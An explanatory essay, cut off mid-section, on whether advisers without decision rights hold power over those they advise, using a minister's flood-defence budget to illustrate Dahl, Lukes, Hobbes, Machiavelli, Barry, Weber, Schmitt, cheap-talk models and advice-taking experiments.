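# The Power of Advisers Who Set the Agenda and Shape Preferences

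## What it means to have power without the right to decide

An adviser is anyone who informs or recommends but has no right to decide. Ministers have civil servants, company boards have consultants, patients have doctors, and many of them now also ask AI systems. Political scientists, economists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether advisers can hold power over the people they advise. They disagree partly about how advice works in practice and partly about what "power" means. An adviser often chooses which options the decider sees and how to describe them, and over a long working relationship may change what the decider wants.

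Suppose a minister must set next year's budget for flood defences at a figure between 0 and 100, and the law gives that choice to the minister alone. An adviser prepares the forecasts of flood damage, the costings and the list of possible budgets. The adviser would like a higher budget than the minister would, perhaps out of conviction, perhaps because the adviser's own department grows with the budget. The minister reads the papers, thinks the matter over and chooses 60, without anyone having given an order or made a threat. With another competent adviser, the minister would have chosen 40.

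The minister here is the principal, meaning the person or body with the right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call that right formal authority, and they call effective control over decisions real authority. Often one party has the right and another has the control. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board of directors, the board may itself be controlled by the top executives, and the executives often rubber-stamp projects proposed by the divisions. A principal can always reverse a subordinate, but in their model a poorly informed principal does better to approve what a well-informed subordinate proposes. The minister has complete formal authority over the flood budget, but whether the adviser has real authority depends on what the minister does with the papers rather than on any statute.

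### Dahl's definition

The usual starting point is a definition from the political scientist Robert Dahl. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), he wrote that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. In Dahl's example, a man who stands on a street corner and "commands" all drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers when he makes them turn at a junction where most would otherwise go straight ahead.

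Dahl turns the idea into a measure. Let p1 be the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p2 the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, in that matter and by that means, is

M = p1 − p2.

In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor does not change that chance, so the request carries no power. A threat to fail the student raises the chance to 99 in 100, so M, the difference between the two chances, is 0.98.

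Suppose the chance of a budget of 60 or more is 0.7 when the minister gets this adviser's papers and 0.2 when the minister gets another adviser's. M is then the difference, 0.5. The comparison is with another adviser rather than with no advice, because a minister always gets papers from somebody. Dahl also asks for the base of the power (the resources behind it), the means (how A uses them) and the scope (which of B's actions it reaches). The adviser's base is knowledge of rivers and accounts, and the means is a set of papers. The scope may be very narrow, since the same adviser may have no effect on the minister's choice of junior colleagues or on how the minister votes.

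The definition does not require A to have a right to decide anything. One of Dahl's examples involves an adviser of sorts. The president of a company announces policies and the top officials comply at once, but it turns out that the head of the sales department had first proposed every one of them to the president. Dahl uses the case to show that the order of events matters when working out who runs the company.

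Order alone is weak evidence, though, and Dahl explains why when he discusses how to rank United States senators by influence. A senator who takes no position of his own, guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it will look as powerful as anyone in the chamber, since the Senate always does what he "supports", but in fact the Senate has power over him. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. An adviser can be a chameleon too. If the head of sales had learned to propose only what the president already favoured, every proposal would go through, but the head of sales would have no power over policy. The share of recommendations that a principal accepts is therefore a poor measure of an adviser's power.

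Dahl confined the definition to relations among human beings. Lazar starts from the same idea in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) and extends it to AI systems. On Lazar's rough test, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could have done otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. The last condition also applies to human advisers. If a construction firm secretly dictates an adviser's papers on flood defences, the firm, not the adviser, has power over the minister.

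### The three faces of power

Much of the later debate was about where to look for this kind of power. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974, expanded in 2005), the sociologist Steven Lukes sorted the answers into three views, which others now call the three faces, or dimensions, of power. The first is getting one's way when people openly disagree over a decision. The second is keeping a challenge from reaching the point of decision. The third is shaping what people want or believe, so that no challenge arises.

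Baldwin argues in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl's 1957 definition is broad enough to include all three faces of power, and that the common reading of Dahl as a theorist of only the first is mistaken. In Baldwin's view, Dahl's critics were attacking the narrower measures Dahl used in a study of city politics in New Haven. Baldwin seems right about the definition, since "do something" can include thinking or wanting something, and Lukes reads "do" in the same wide sense. The faces are best understood as different places to look for the difference that A makes. Advisers seldom have much first-face power because they do not get a vote, and anyone who looks only at open contests will find that ministers beat their advisers nearly every time.

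### Beliefs, options and wants

The sociologist Peter Hedström (2006), in *Explaining Social Change*, treats a person's desires, beliefs and opportunities as the immediate causes of what the person does. It follows that an adviser without a vote can influence a decision only by affecting one or more of the principal's desires, beliefs and options. The adviser on flood defences could have moved the minister from 40 to 60 through any of these.

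The adviser might have influenced the minister's beliefs. The papers forecast more flooding than the minister expected, so the minister, who wants to prevent flood damage at reasonable cost, concludes that 40 is too little.

Or the adviser might have worked on the options. The forecasts are the same as any adviser would have given, but the papers list only three budgets: 10, 60 and 90. The minister, who would have liked 40, takes the nearest figure, 60. Hedström, however, counts as an opportunity only what is really open to a person, whatever the person believes. If the minister could have crossed out all three figures and written 40, that option was always open, and the adviser changed only the minister's belief about which budgets were available. If the budget is due that night and only the three listed figures have costings, 40 is no longer an option. Both situations occur, and they may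 feel the same to the minister.

The remaining possibility is that the adviser changed what the minister wants. Over two years the adviser has taken the minister to flooded towns and arranged meetings with families who lost their homes. The minister's forecasts have not changed, and the list runs from 0 to 100. But the minister now cares more about sparing people a flood and less about saving taxpayers' money, and so chooses 60.

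This last kind of change is called preference shaping, and other changes are easily mistaken for it. A minister who says "I used to prefer 40 and now I prefer 60" has reported a new preference between budgets, which a new forecast alone could produce. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley separates the possibilities formally. In the simplest model, all changes of preference come from new information, while fundamental beliefs and desires stay fixed. A second model also lets the person's prior beliefs change, and only the most general model lets fundamental desires change. The visits to flooded towns could fit any of the three, since a minister who meets the families also learns facts about what floods do.

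Anyone outside the room sees only a budget of 60. Hedström uses an example to show how hard it is to infer the reasons for an action from the action itself. Mr Smith may leave home without an umbrella on a rainy day because he read yesterday's forecast by mistake, because he likes walking in the rain, or because his son took the only umbrella in the house. The economist Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that economists have commonly dealt with this by assuming what people expect. Often the observer also doesn't know which options were on the list.

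Manski's remedy is to measure people's expectations directly, as probabilities. Someone investigating the flood budget could ask the minister how likely a serious flood is, both before and after the minister reads the papers. They could also give the minister an independent forecast, or a list of options that includes 40, and see whether the minister goes back to choosing 40. If so, the minister's beliefs or options explain the choice of 60. If the minister still chooses 60 with good forecasts and a full list, a change in what the minister wants becomes the likelier explanation, though someone other than the adviser may have caused it. Experiments allow this kind of testing and few real decisions do, which is one reason to take experiments seriously when the historical record so often shows only the outcome.

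### Two questions about the adviser

Views on whether advisers have power divide on whether the decision would have been different with another adviser, and on whether that difference served the adviser's ends against the principal's.

Lukes points out that every claim that someone exercised power implies a claim about what would have happened otherwise. When two people openly disagree, the loser has already said what he would have done. But a minister and a trusted adviser may not disagree at all, in which case the investigator has to find other grounds for thinking that the minister would have chosen 40.

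An adviser can get the budget they wanted without having done anything to bring it about, if the minister was going to choose 60 whoever wrote the papers. *Power and Luck*, by Lukes and Haglund, discusses a proposal to call this luck, which lets some people get what they want without trying, and to treat it as separate from power. Influence can also be missed when two officials each send the minister papers that would have been enough on their own to move the budget from 40 to 60. Without either one of them the budget would still be 60, so neither made a difference, yet it would be odd to conclude that the minister acted free of official influence. Lukes says that both exercise power in an "operative" sense, though neither does in the "effective" sense of changing the result. Similarly, when a body of advisers shares a training and an outlook, swapping one for another may change nothing,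 so judging their influence requires a comparison with a differently minded group.

To answer the question about ends, we need to know the minister's aims. Suppose the minister wants to protect every town where the expected flood damage exceeds the cost of protection. The adviser surveys the rivers and finds several such towns that everyone had thought safe. Another adviser would have missed them, and protecting them raises the budget to 60. The adviser changed the decision, but the change served the minister's aim. This is useful advice, even though the adviser is also pleased with 60.

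Suppose there are no such towns and the adviser has inflated the forecasts. The budget again goes from 40 to 60, and the adviser is as pleased as before. This time the answer to both questions is yes. An observer who measured only the size of the adviser's effect would get 20 in both cases.

Many real cases probably lie in between. The adviser might survey only the rivers where protection looked too thin and leave out those where it looked too generous. Every statement in the papers would be true, but a full survey would have supported a budget of only 50. Ten points of the increase would then serve the minister, while the other ten would serve the adviser against the minister's interests.

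Theorists have disagreed about whether ends belong in the definition of power. Dahl's original measure leaves out A's intentions and allows for negative power, as when a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn reliably sends the boy off swimming. An adviser who lobbied so hard that an irritated minister cut the budget to 30 would also have negative power. According to Baldwin, Dahl revised the definition in 1976 to require that B's change of behaviour follow from A's preferences. Lukes had gone much further in 1974, saying that A exercises power over B only when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. By that definition, the honest surveyor has influence over the minister but no power. In the 2005 edition, Lukes called this definition a mistake because people can be powerful by advancing the interests of others, and he described domination as only one kind of power.

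Baldwin, following Dahl, sensibly concludes that we should keep the ideas of power and interests separate, and that we can still say everything about them that we could say before. An adviser can have a great deal of power in Dahl's sense and use all of it for the minister's good. Advice that works purely by giving good reasons remains an awkward case. Lukes was inclined to answer both yes and no when asked whether rational persuasion is a form of power. The adviser caused the minister to choose differently, but the minister accepted the reasons freely, and one could equally credit the reasons for the change.

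Someone who holds that the decider keeps the power will stress that the minister can ignore the papers, ask for a second opinion or find another adviser, so the minister has allowed whatever difference the adviser makes. Someone who thinks that superior knowledge gives the adviser real authority will reply that ministers cannot correct what they cannot check. On the view that choosing the options is power, the adviser may make a large difference without saying anything false. If the adviser has shaped the minister's wants, the question of ends becomes hard even to state, because a budget of 60 may be exactly what the minister wants now but 20 more than the minister wanted two years ago.

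## The case that whoever decides holds the power

The minister who set the flood budget at 60 could have rejected the papers and written 40. On one old and respectable view, a principal who can turn down advice has the power, and the adviser has only as much effect as the principal allows. The view began as a claim about who answers for a decision. It later became a claim about how a sensible principal handles advice from people with interests of their own, which economists have worked out in exact terms.

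### Counsel and command

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes distinguished command from counsel. Someone who commands says "Do this" and gives no reason except their own will, while someone who counsels gives reasons based on the benefit to the hearer. A person who has promised to obey can be obliged to follow a command, but nobody can be obliged to follow counsel, because the harm of ignoring it falls on whoever ignores it. Hobbes adds that whoever asks for advice is the "author of it" and so cannot fairly punish the adviser for giving it. On this account, the minister is responsible for the whole flood budget, no matter who wrote the papers.

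This argument is about rights, and an adviser without any right may still have a large effect. But Hobbes says that if a man covenants to follow counsel, the counsel turns into a command. A minister who promised to sign whatever figure the adviser proposed would therefore have given away the decision, while one who signs only out of habit can still stop at any time.

Hobbes says that a person's own senses have no interest in what the person does next, but a state's counsellors often have "particular ends and passions" that make their advice suspect. He warns the sovereign that advice delivered with vehement urging and figures of speech probably serves the adviser. He also thinks the sovereign should hear advisers one at a time, so that he can interrupt and test their reasons, because in an assembly many people vote with the most eloquent speaker or keep quiet for fear of giving offence. Hobbes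 thinks many advisers help only when one person makes the final decision, and he compares the ruler to a tennis player. A ruler who consults good advisers separately is like a player with able partners. One who relies only on his own judgement does next best, and one who must wait for a council to agree does worst, like a player whom others push to the ball in a wheelbarrow.

Niccolò Machiavelli had made a similar case in *The Prince* more than a century earlier, with more attention to the ruler's ability. He wrote that a prince should choose a few wise advisers, let them speak freely on the matters he raises, question them about everything and then form his own conclusions. Refusing advice altogether does not protect a ruler. Machiavelli's example is the Emperor Maximilian, whose own agent said that he consulted no one and yet never got his way. Maximilian kept his plans secret until he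 began to carry them out. The people around him then objected, and he gave in.

Machiavelli also argues that a prince cannot look wise merely because he has good advisers. In his view, advisers pursue their own interests, and a foolish prince can neither control them nor see through them, so "good counsels, whencesoever they come, are born of the wisdom of the prince." His one exception is a foolish prince who hands all his affairs to a single very able person, who might govern well for a time but would then take the state. With this large exception, Machiavelli accepts that an incompetent decider can lose power to an adviser while still in office, so he is claiming only that a competent one keeps it.

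### Who wins when people disagree

In the mid-twentieth century, American political scientists known as pluralists turned the idea that power can be seen in decisions into a research method. They argued that power in American cities was spread among many groups. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had studied Atlanta by asking well-informed residents who its leaders were. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl instead studied decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, in three areas: urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. As Baldwin recounts, Dahl considered the people who successfully initiated policy proposals the most influential, and found that they differed from one area to the next. Dahl's student Nelson Polsby defended the method by arguing that when people openly want different things, the outcome comes close to an experimental test of who can affect it.

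Advisers often have a reputation as the real power behind a minister, and Hunter's method would record that reputation. A pluralist would instead list the decisions on which the minister and adviser disagreed and count how often each got their way. By that measure, most advisers would have little power.

Counting successful proposals can overstate an adviser's influence, because a chameleon, who proposes what the minister already wants, would score well. The more informative cases are those in which the minister had already stated a different preference. Baldwin points out that success in initiating and vetoing proposals was only one of six measures of influence in Dahl's book, although critics treated it as the whole method. Critics also replied that studying decisions misses issues that never come up for decision, and scholars still disagree about whether such issues can be studied.

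### Power and luck

Many advisers get what they want without any open disagreement. The political philosopher Brian Barry, in an article of 1980 that asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky, separated two reasons why this might happen. Call the chance that people get the outcome they want when they try for it their success. Call the chance that they would have got it without trying their luck. What their own efforts add, which Barry called decisiveness, is then

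decisiveness = success − luck.

Suppose the flood budget is 60 or more in nine out of ten years when the adviser argues for it, and would have been in eight of those ten years if the adviser had kept quiet. The adviser's success is 0.9, of which 0.8 is luck, leaving 0.1 as influence. Subtracting luck from success has the same form as Dahl's measure of power.

Keith Dowding, a political scientist who took up Barry's argument in the 1990s, added that luck can be systematic. A government may pursue economic growth to win re-election, and business owners then benefit year after year without doing anything to bring it about. Advisers are often in the same position, since ministers tend to appoint people who already think as they do. A minister who wants strong flood defences picks an adviser who wants them too, and the budget goes up. The near-perfect match between the adviser's wishes and the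 outcomes comes from the minister's choice of adviser.

Barry's subtraction takes people's wants as given. If the minister favours 60 only because the same adviser spent two years arguing for it, the adviser's luck this year results from that earlier influence. The argument is a good reply to anyone who infers power from agreement alone, but it doesn't address how the agreement came about.

### Why a known bias makes advice vague

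This view is harder to defend when the adviser knows much more than the principal and wants something different. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the model that economists still use for this case. The adviser has information, the principal takes the action, and the action affects both. The adviser can send any message without penalty and the principal cannot check it, which is why economists call such messages cheap talk.

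The simplest version fits the flood budget. Let x be the right budget from the minister's point of view, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 100. The adviser knows x, but the minister knows only that every value is equally likely. If the minister chooses y, the minister's loss is (y − x)² and the adviser's is (y − x − b)², where b is the adviser's bias, or how much more than x the adviser would like to spend. The minister knows b. Suppose b is 0.05, or five points on the scale of 100.

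No exact figure from the adviser is credible, because if the minister believed it, the adviser would have a reason to inflate it. The minister can't correct for this by subtracting five from whatever figure the adviser gives. An adviser who expects that will add ten, a minister who expects ten will subtract ten, and the adviser will then add fifteen.

A rough statement can survive. Suppose the adviser says only which of several ranges the right budget lies in, and the minister then chooses the middle of that range, which is the best guess. Take two neighbouring ranges that meet at a point a, with the lower one of length L and the upper one of length K. The minister's two possible choices are a − L/2 and a + K/2. If the right budget is exactly a, the adviser's favourite budget is a + b, and for the ranges to hold, the adviser must be indifferent between the two choices at that point. Otherwise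 an adviser who found the right budget just to one side of a would prefer to name the wrong range. So a + b has to be halfway between the two choices:

a + b = a + (K − L)/4, which gives K = L + 4b.

Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by 4b. With N ranges, the first of length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1. The first range can have a positive length only if

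2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With b = 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so the adviser can send at most three distinct messages. The first range has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and each later one is 0.2 longer. On the scale of 100, the minister can learn only this much:

| Where the right budget lies | How often this happens | What the minister chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13.3 | 13.3% | 6.7 |
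| 13.3 to 46.7 | 33.3% | 30 |
| 46.7 to 100 | 53.3% | 73.3 |

The adviser has no reason to lie about the range. Suppose the right budget is 46, which falls in the middle range, and the adviser would like 51. Naming the top range would produce a budget of 73.3, which is 22.3 too high for the adviser. Naming the middle range produces 30, which is 21 too low, so telling the truth is slightly better. The top range has to be so wide because the adviser is always tempted to claim it, and its width makes a false claim unattractive.

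The minister's choices, weighted by how often each occurs, average 50. That is also the average of the right budgets, and what the minister would spend on average with an unbiased adviser. The adviser wants five points more every year but doesn't raise average spending. This holds for other numbers too, because a minister with squared losses always chooses the expected right budget given the message. Over many decisions, the choices must therefore have the same average as the right budgets.

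The bias destroys information, which leaves both sides worse off. The minister's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 12.6 points, compared with 28.9 without any advice and zero with an unbiased adviser. The adviser's typical distance from his or her preferred budget is about 13.6 points, but it would be only five if the adviser could make a binding promise to report the exact figure. Advice is more precise when the two sides' interests are closer. A bias of one point allows seven messages, while a bias of ten points allows only two. At 25 points or more, the minister learns nothing and may as well choose 50.

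The model always has other equilibria (patterns of behaviour in which neither side gains by changing its own behaviour alone), including one in which the minister ignores every message and the adviser therefore has no reason to say anything informative. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges before the adviser learns the facts. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The tutorial *Cheap talk and strategic communication* lists legislatures, diplomacy and organisations among the model's applications.

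The adviser in the table still changes the decision a lot. When the right budget is 60, the minister spends 73.3 with the advice and would have spent 50 without it, which is power in Dahl's sense. But people usually fear a steady pull towards the adviser's ends, and a minister who knows the adviser's bias does not suffer one.

Keeping the decision does have a drawback. If the minister let the adviser set the budget, it would be five points too high nearly every year, a much smaller error than 12.6. In this example, a rational minister who cared only about the budget would give the decision away. Keeping it can be better when the adviser chooses what to investigate. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who decides what to learn about and whose interests partly match the decision-maker's. An expert who will make the decision learns whatever serves the expert. If the expert has to persuade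 someone else, that person discounts the advice, and Deimen and Szalay identify problems in which this leads the expert to gather information that is equally useful to both. In those problems, the decision-maker does better by keeping the decision and asking for advice.

The principal can also gain when advice is transmitted imperfectly. In *Noisy Talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) find that, in the flood-budget version of the model, the right small chance of a message going astray improves communication for both sides at almost every level of bias. For most ministers this is only of theoretical interest, and asking somebody else is more practical.

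### Rival advisers

Whether a rival helps depends partly on whether advisers can lie. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into cheap talk, in which advisers can say anything, and verifiable disclosure, in which they can withhold evidence but not fake it.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied disclosure in 1986. If the adviser has genuine river surveys and can only show or hide them, a wary minister can assume that anything hidden would have supported a lower budget. An adviser whose surveys support 60 will then show them, because the minister would take silence to mean less than 60. An adviser whose surveys support 50 will show them for the same reason, and so on down the scale until only the adviser with the weakest possible case has nothing to gain from speaking. The minister therefore learns everything from one self-interested source.

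This requires a minister who knows what evidence the adviser has and which way the adviser leans. Milgrom and Roberts showed that a less shrewd minister can still reach the right decision when advisers compete. Suppose a rivers official wants more spending, a treasury official wants less, and both have all the surveys. If the right figure is 60 and the minister is about to spend 70, the treasury official produces the survey that shows 60 is right. If the minister is about to spend 50, the rivers official produces it. The minister does not need to reason about anyone's motives, provided that for every possible mistake at least one adviser wants to correct it and can prove that it is a mistake.

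Marco Battaglini found in 2002 that a decision-maker can learn everything rival advisers know, even when the advisers can't prove their claims, if the decision has more than one part. Suppose the minister must set one budget for sea walls and another for river banks. One adviser shares the minister's aims on sea walls but wants too much for river banks, and the other shares the minister's aims on river banks but wants too much for sea walls. The minister can follow each adviser only on the budget where their aims agree. Neither adviser then gains by lying, because neither can influence the budget they want to distort. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, give the example of a legislator whose advisers each offer impartial advice on only certain areas of a bill.

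Battaglini's result covers less convenient cases too. Suppose one adviser wants to add the same amount to the budgets for river banks and sea walls, and the other wants to move money from river banks to sea walls without changing the total. Both advisers are biased about each budget, but the first has no bias about the difference between the two, and the second has none about the total. A minister who asks the first adviser about the difference and the second about the total can work out both figures exactly.

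People find this hard to do. In *Communication with Multiple Senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2015) had participants play a game with two advisers and two issues, in which the decision-maker had to find the one correct point out of 129,600. When each adviser was impartial on one of the issues, just under a quarter of decisions were exactly right and many others were close. When the experimenters rotated the biases so that decision-makers had to combine information across the issues, as in the example of the sum and the difference, decisions no longer matched the theory. The advisers exaggerated in their own favour in much the same way in both versions. The decision-makers were fairly good at allowing for bias within each issue, but they treated the issues as separate problems and missed what they could have learned by comparing them. Vespa and Wilson conclude that whoever frames the questions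 could improve the flow of information, and in a ministry that person may well be another adviser.

The theory is also fragile. Lu (2017) considers only patterns of advice that still work when advisers might observe the facts with some error, and finds that several advisers then reveal only a range in which the truth lies, much as a single adviser does. Lu's results favour consulting advisers with small and opposite biases. Battaglini assumes that each adviser knows everything relevant, whereas in most ministries each specialist knows only a part. In *Decentralized Advice*, Feddersen and Gradwohl model advisers who hold separate but interdependent pieces of information, and find that their cheap talk to a single decision-maker conveys nothing. Advisers who agree on a story in advance would spoil all of these schemes, which gives some modern support to Hobbes's preference for hearing them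 separately.

### How people treat advice in experiments

If principals gave in to advice too easily, none of this would protect them. Psychologists have tested how much people yield with a simple procedure. A participant makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance towards the adviser that the participant moves:

weight = (final − initial) / (advice − initial).

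A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. When the adviser is about as well informed as the participant, a weight near 0.5 usually gives the most accurate answers, because averaging cancels some of the errors.

People typically move less than halfway toward the advice they receive. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that participants discounted advice relative to their own opinions, and that advisers could lose a good reputation more easily than they could gain one. For *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, gave them advice from other students, and offered a bonus for accuracy. The average weight on advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students gave it a weight below one half. One of Yaniv's sample questions asks when the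 Suez Canal opened, with a first guess of 1905 and advice of 1830. A weight of 0.27 would produce a final answer of about 1885, while equal weighting would produce 1867 or 1868, close to the correct date of 1869.

The students who knew more discounted the advice more. In two further studies Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the participant's own estimate, and participants tended to give it less weight as that distance grew. Both tendencies help a principal resist a pushy adviser. If a minister starts at 40 and gives advice a weight of 0.27, an adviser who wants 60 would have to recommend 114, which is off the scale, and the minister would probably give such an extreme recommendation even less weight.

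People outside the Israeli student samples also discount advice. In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), Schultze and Chen found that Chinese participants took more advice than German participants, though still less than would have served them best. The newest meta-analysis, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ* by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues (2026), suggests that the average weight people give advice combines different habits. It pooled more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies and separated the decisions to reject advice, adopt it fully or compromise. Compromise was the most common and full adoption was fairly rare, but results varied widely, and in some studies people rejected advice more often than they compromised.

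This is good evidence that people do not simply hand over their judgement, but weaker evidence that they correct for bias as Crawford and Sobel's minister does. Yaniv's advisers were fellow students with nothing to gain, and participants in the earlier experiments discounted good advice as well as poor. Yaniv's explanation is that people can see their own reasons but not the adviser's. Jaquiery (2021) suggests in *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* that discounting advice may still be sensible, because outside the laboratory a person who trusts too readily can come to serious harm.

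Experiments are less reassuring when advisers have something to gain. Vespa and Wilson reviewed earlier tests of Crawford and Sobel's model with one adviser. They report that a larger bias reduced the information that got through, as the theory predicts, but that advisers told the truth more often than predicted and decision-makers believed them too readily. Chung and Harbaugh found that decision-makers partly discounted a biased recommendation, and that openness about the adviser's incentives can improve communication but does not guarantee unbiased advice.

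The laboratory also differs from a ministry because participants in these studies write down their own estimate before they see any advice, and they discount the advice by staying close to that estimate. A minister who first sees the question in the adviser's papers has no earlier estimate to stay close to.

### What the principal has to bring

To discount advice correctly, a principal has to know the adviser's bias. If the minister in the flood example wrongly believes the adviser is unbiased and so adopts every figure, the adviser can add five points each time, and the average budget rises from 50 to about 55. The advice then shifts the average decision toward what the adviser wants, which it doesn't do in Crawford and Sobel's model. Machiavelli's foolish prince, who cannot see through his counsellors, is in this position.

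The principal also has to know which options exist. Crawford and Sobel let the minister choose any budget from 0 to 100, and Hobbes describes counsel as showing the consequences of an action that someone is already considering. But a minister may correct the forecasts perfectly, conclude that 40 is right and then find that only budgets of 10, 60 and 90 have costings, and distrusting the adviser will not supply one for 40.

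The model also requires the minister's preferences to be fixed, because the bias, b, is the distance between what the adviser wants and what the minister wants. An adviser can close that distance by adopting the minister's view, or by changing the minister's view over two years of visits to flooded towns. The model gives the same result in both cases: b is zero, so the adviser can report the exact figure and the minister has every reason to accept it.

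## The case that knowing more gives an adviser real authority

A minister with many other decisions to make may not have time to question advisers, hear their rivals and find out what each of them wants. Sociologists developed the view, which economists later formalized, that control then passes to whoever has studied the matter, even though the minister keeps the right to decide.

### Officials and antechambers

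The German sociologist Max Weber thought a trained permanent official was more likely to get his way in the long run than the cabinet minister above him, who is not a specialist. He held this view even though officials own neither their posts nor the money and equipment they work with, and must account for all of it. In the modern state, he added, only ministers and presidents need no technical qualifications for their posts (Weber, 1947, *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, translated into English after his death in 1920).

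Weber thought officials had both technical training and knowledge of particular facts, which they pick up on the job and keep in their files. An outside engineer could check the flood adviser's calculations, but perhaps nobody outside the department knows which farmers have refused to sell land for embankments, or why the last scheme ran over budget. Officials can keep such knowledge secret, and Weber thought official secrecy came from the striving for power.

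Weber also wrote that the administrative machinery normally keeps running after a revolution or an enemy occupation, much as it did under the previous government. This is evidence that officials are hard to replace, but they then carry out the new rulers' policies. Being indispensable does not by itself bring power, since slaves did not hold power even in economies that could not do without them. Weber's stronger point is that a minister who isn't a specialist can control the officials only to a very limited degree.

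The German jurist Carl Schmitt put more weight on access than on expertise. In a 1954 dialogue, translated into Spanish as *Coloquio sobre el poder y sobre el acceso al poderoso*, he argued that even the most absolute prince depends on reports and advisers, and can take in only a tiny fraction of the facts, proposals and lies around him. Anyone who gets to speak to the ruler, whether a responsible minister or a friend he listens to, therefore already shares in his power. Schmitt called the place where such people gather the antechamber, and held that every increase in direct power also increases the indirect influence around it.

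Rulers who resent this dependence usually end up depending on someone else. Schmitt's examples include the caliph Harun al-Rashid, who went round the taverns of Baghdad in disguise to learn the truth, and Frederick the Great, who in old age spoke frankly only to his valet. The valet became influential, though he remained as loyal and honest as before. When Bismarck resigned as German chancellor in 1890, he and the Kaiser disagreed about many policies, but Schmitt thinks the central issue in the resignation letter was access. Bismarck wanted to be free to talk to anyone he liked, but denied that the Kaiser had the right to hear a minister without Bismarck in the room.

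Schmitt had a personal interest in this theory. He had supported the Nazi regime, and in 1947 American prosecutors at Nuremberg questioned him as a possible defendant before releasing him without charge. Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power*, reads the dialogue as partly a defence against the accusation of involvement with the regime, since Schmitt wanted the Americans to see him as an intellectual without access to power. The dialogue names Stalin and Roosevelt as holders of immense power but never mentions Hitler. If power belongs to those in the antechamber, someone who was never admitted to it bears little responsibility for how that power was used.

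Schmitt's argument may be right even if it is self-serving. Concentrating power plausibly makes a ruler more dependent on officials, since an absolute monarch may learn about the country only from them, while a constitutional king also hears public criticism. But Schmitt's cases are anecdotes, and one that he discusses at length comes from a play by Schiller. He doesn't show that Frederick's valet changed any decision, and a courtier who sees the king every day may be one of Dahl's chameleons. To support the claim that everyone with access shares in power, Schmitt would need to explain when rulers follow advice and when they ignore it.

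### When the principal overrules and when she signs

Aghion and Tirole gave such an account, and credited Weber as an influence. Suppose the minister must choose a site for a flood barrier from a long list, and at first the sites all look alike to both her and the adviser. Her best site would be worth B to her, and the adviser's best site, perhaps the easiest one to manage, would be worth b to the adviser. For each of them, at least one site would be a disaster, so neither wants to pick at random.

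Both then decide how hard to study the list. The minister learns what every site is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the adviser, with probability e. Raising either probability takes more effort.

A minister who has learned the facts builds on her own favourite site and overrules any other recommendation. If only the adviser has learned them, the adviser recommends their own favourite, and the minister approves it as long as it is better for her, on average, than building nothing. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and say that the adviser then has real authority. If neither has learned the facts, nobody builds a barrier.

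How much the minister gets from rubber-stamping depends on congruence, α, a number above 0 and no higher than 1. On average, the adviser's favourite site is worth αB to her. In the simplest case, every site that isn't a disaster is worth either B or nothing to her, and α is the probability that she and the adviser have the same favourite. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

The first term is the chance that she learns the facts times the value of her favourite site. In the second term, (1 − E)e is the chance that the adviser learns the facts and she does not, and αB is what she then gets. The last term, g(E), is the cost of her effort.

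If E is 0.2, e is 0.8 and α is 0.7, the minister decides in 20% of cases, the adviser decides in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, and nothing happens in the other 16%. Before subtracting anything for her effort, the minister gets 0.2B + 0.64 × 0.7B = 0.648B on average. Without the adviser, the same effort would have brought her 0.2B.

The minister in Crawford and Sobel's model could correct for a known bias by choosing a different budget. Here she can't safely correct for it by choosing a different site, even if she knows exactly how often the adviser's favourite differs from hers, because any other site might be a disaster. She can only accept or reject the adviser's recommendation, and on average she does better by accepting it.

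The minister still has some protection. If congruence were so low that the adviser's favourite was worse for her than no barrier, she would refuse to sign. Aghion and Tirole also note that if some sites would harm only the minister, and the adviser can prove what a site is worth, she can require proof that the proposed site is not one of them before approving it. An uninformed principal can therefore rule out harm even if she cannot find the best option.

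### Whether this is power over the minister

The comparison between 0.648B and 0.2B slightly overstates the adviser's value, because a minister without an adviser would study harder. In the model, she increases her effort until its marginal cost equals its marginal gain, (1 − αe)B. That gain is 0.44B with this adviser and B without one. If her effort costs 1.1BE², she would choose E = 0.2 with the adviser and about 0.45 alone. After subtracting that cost, she would have about 0.60B with the adviser and 0.23B alone, so she still gains a great deal from having one.

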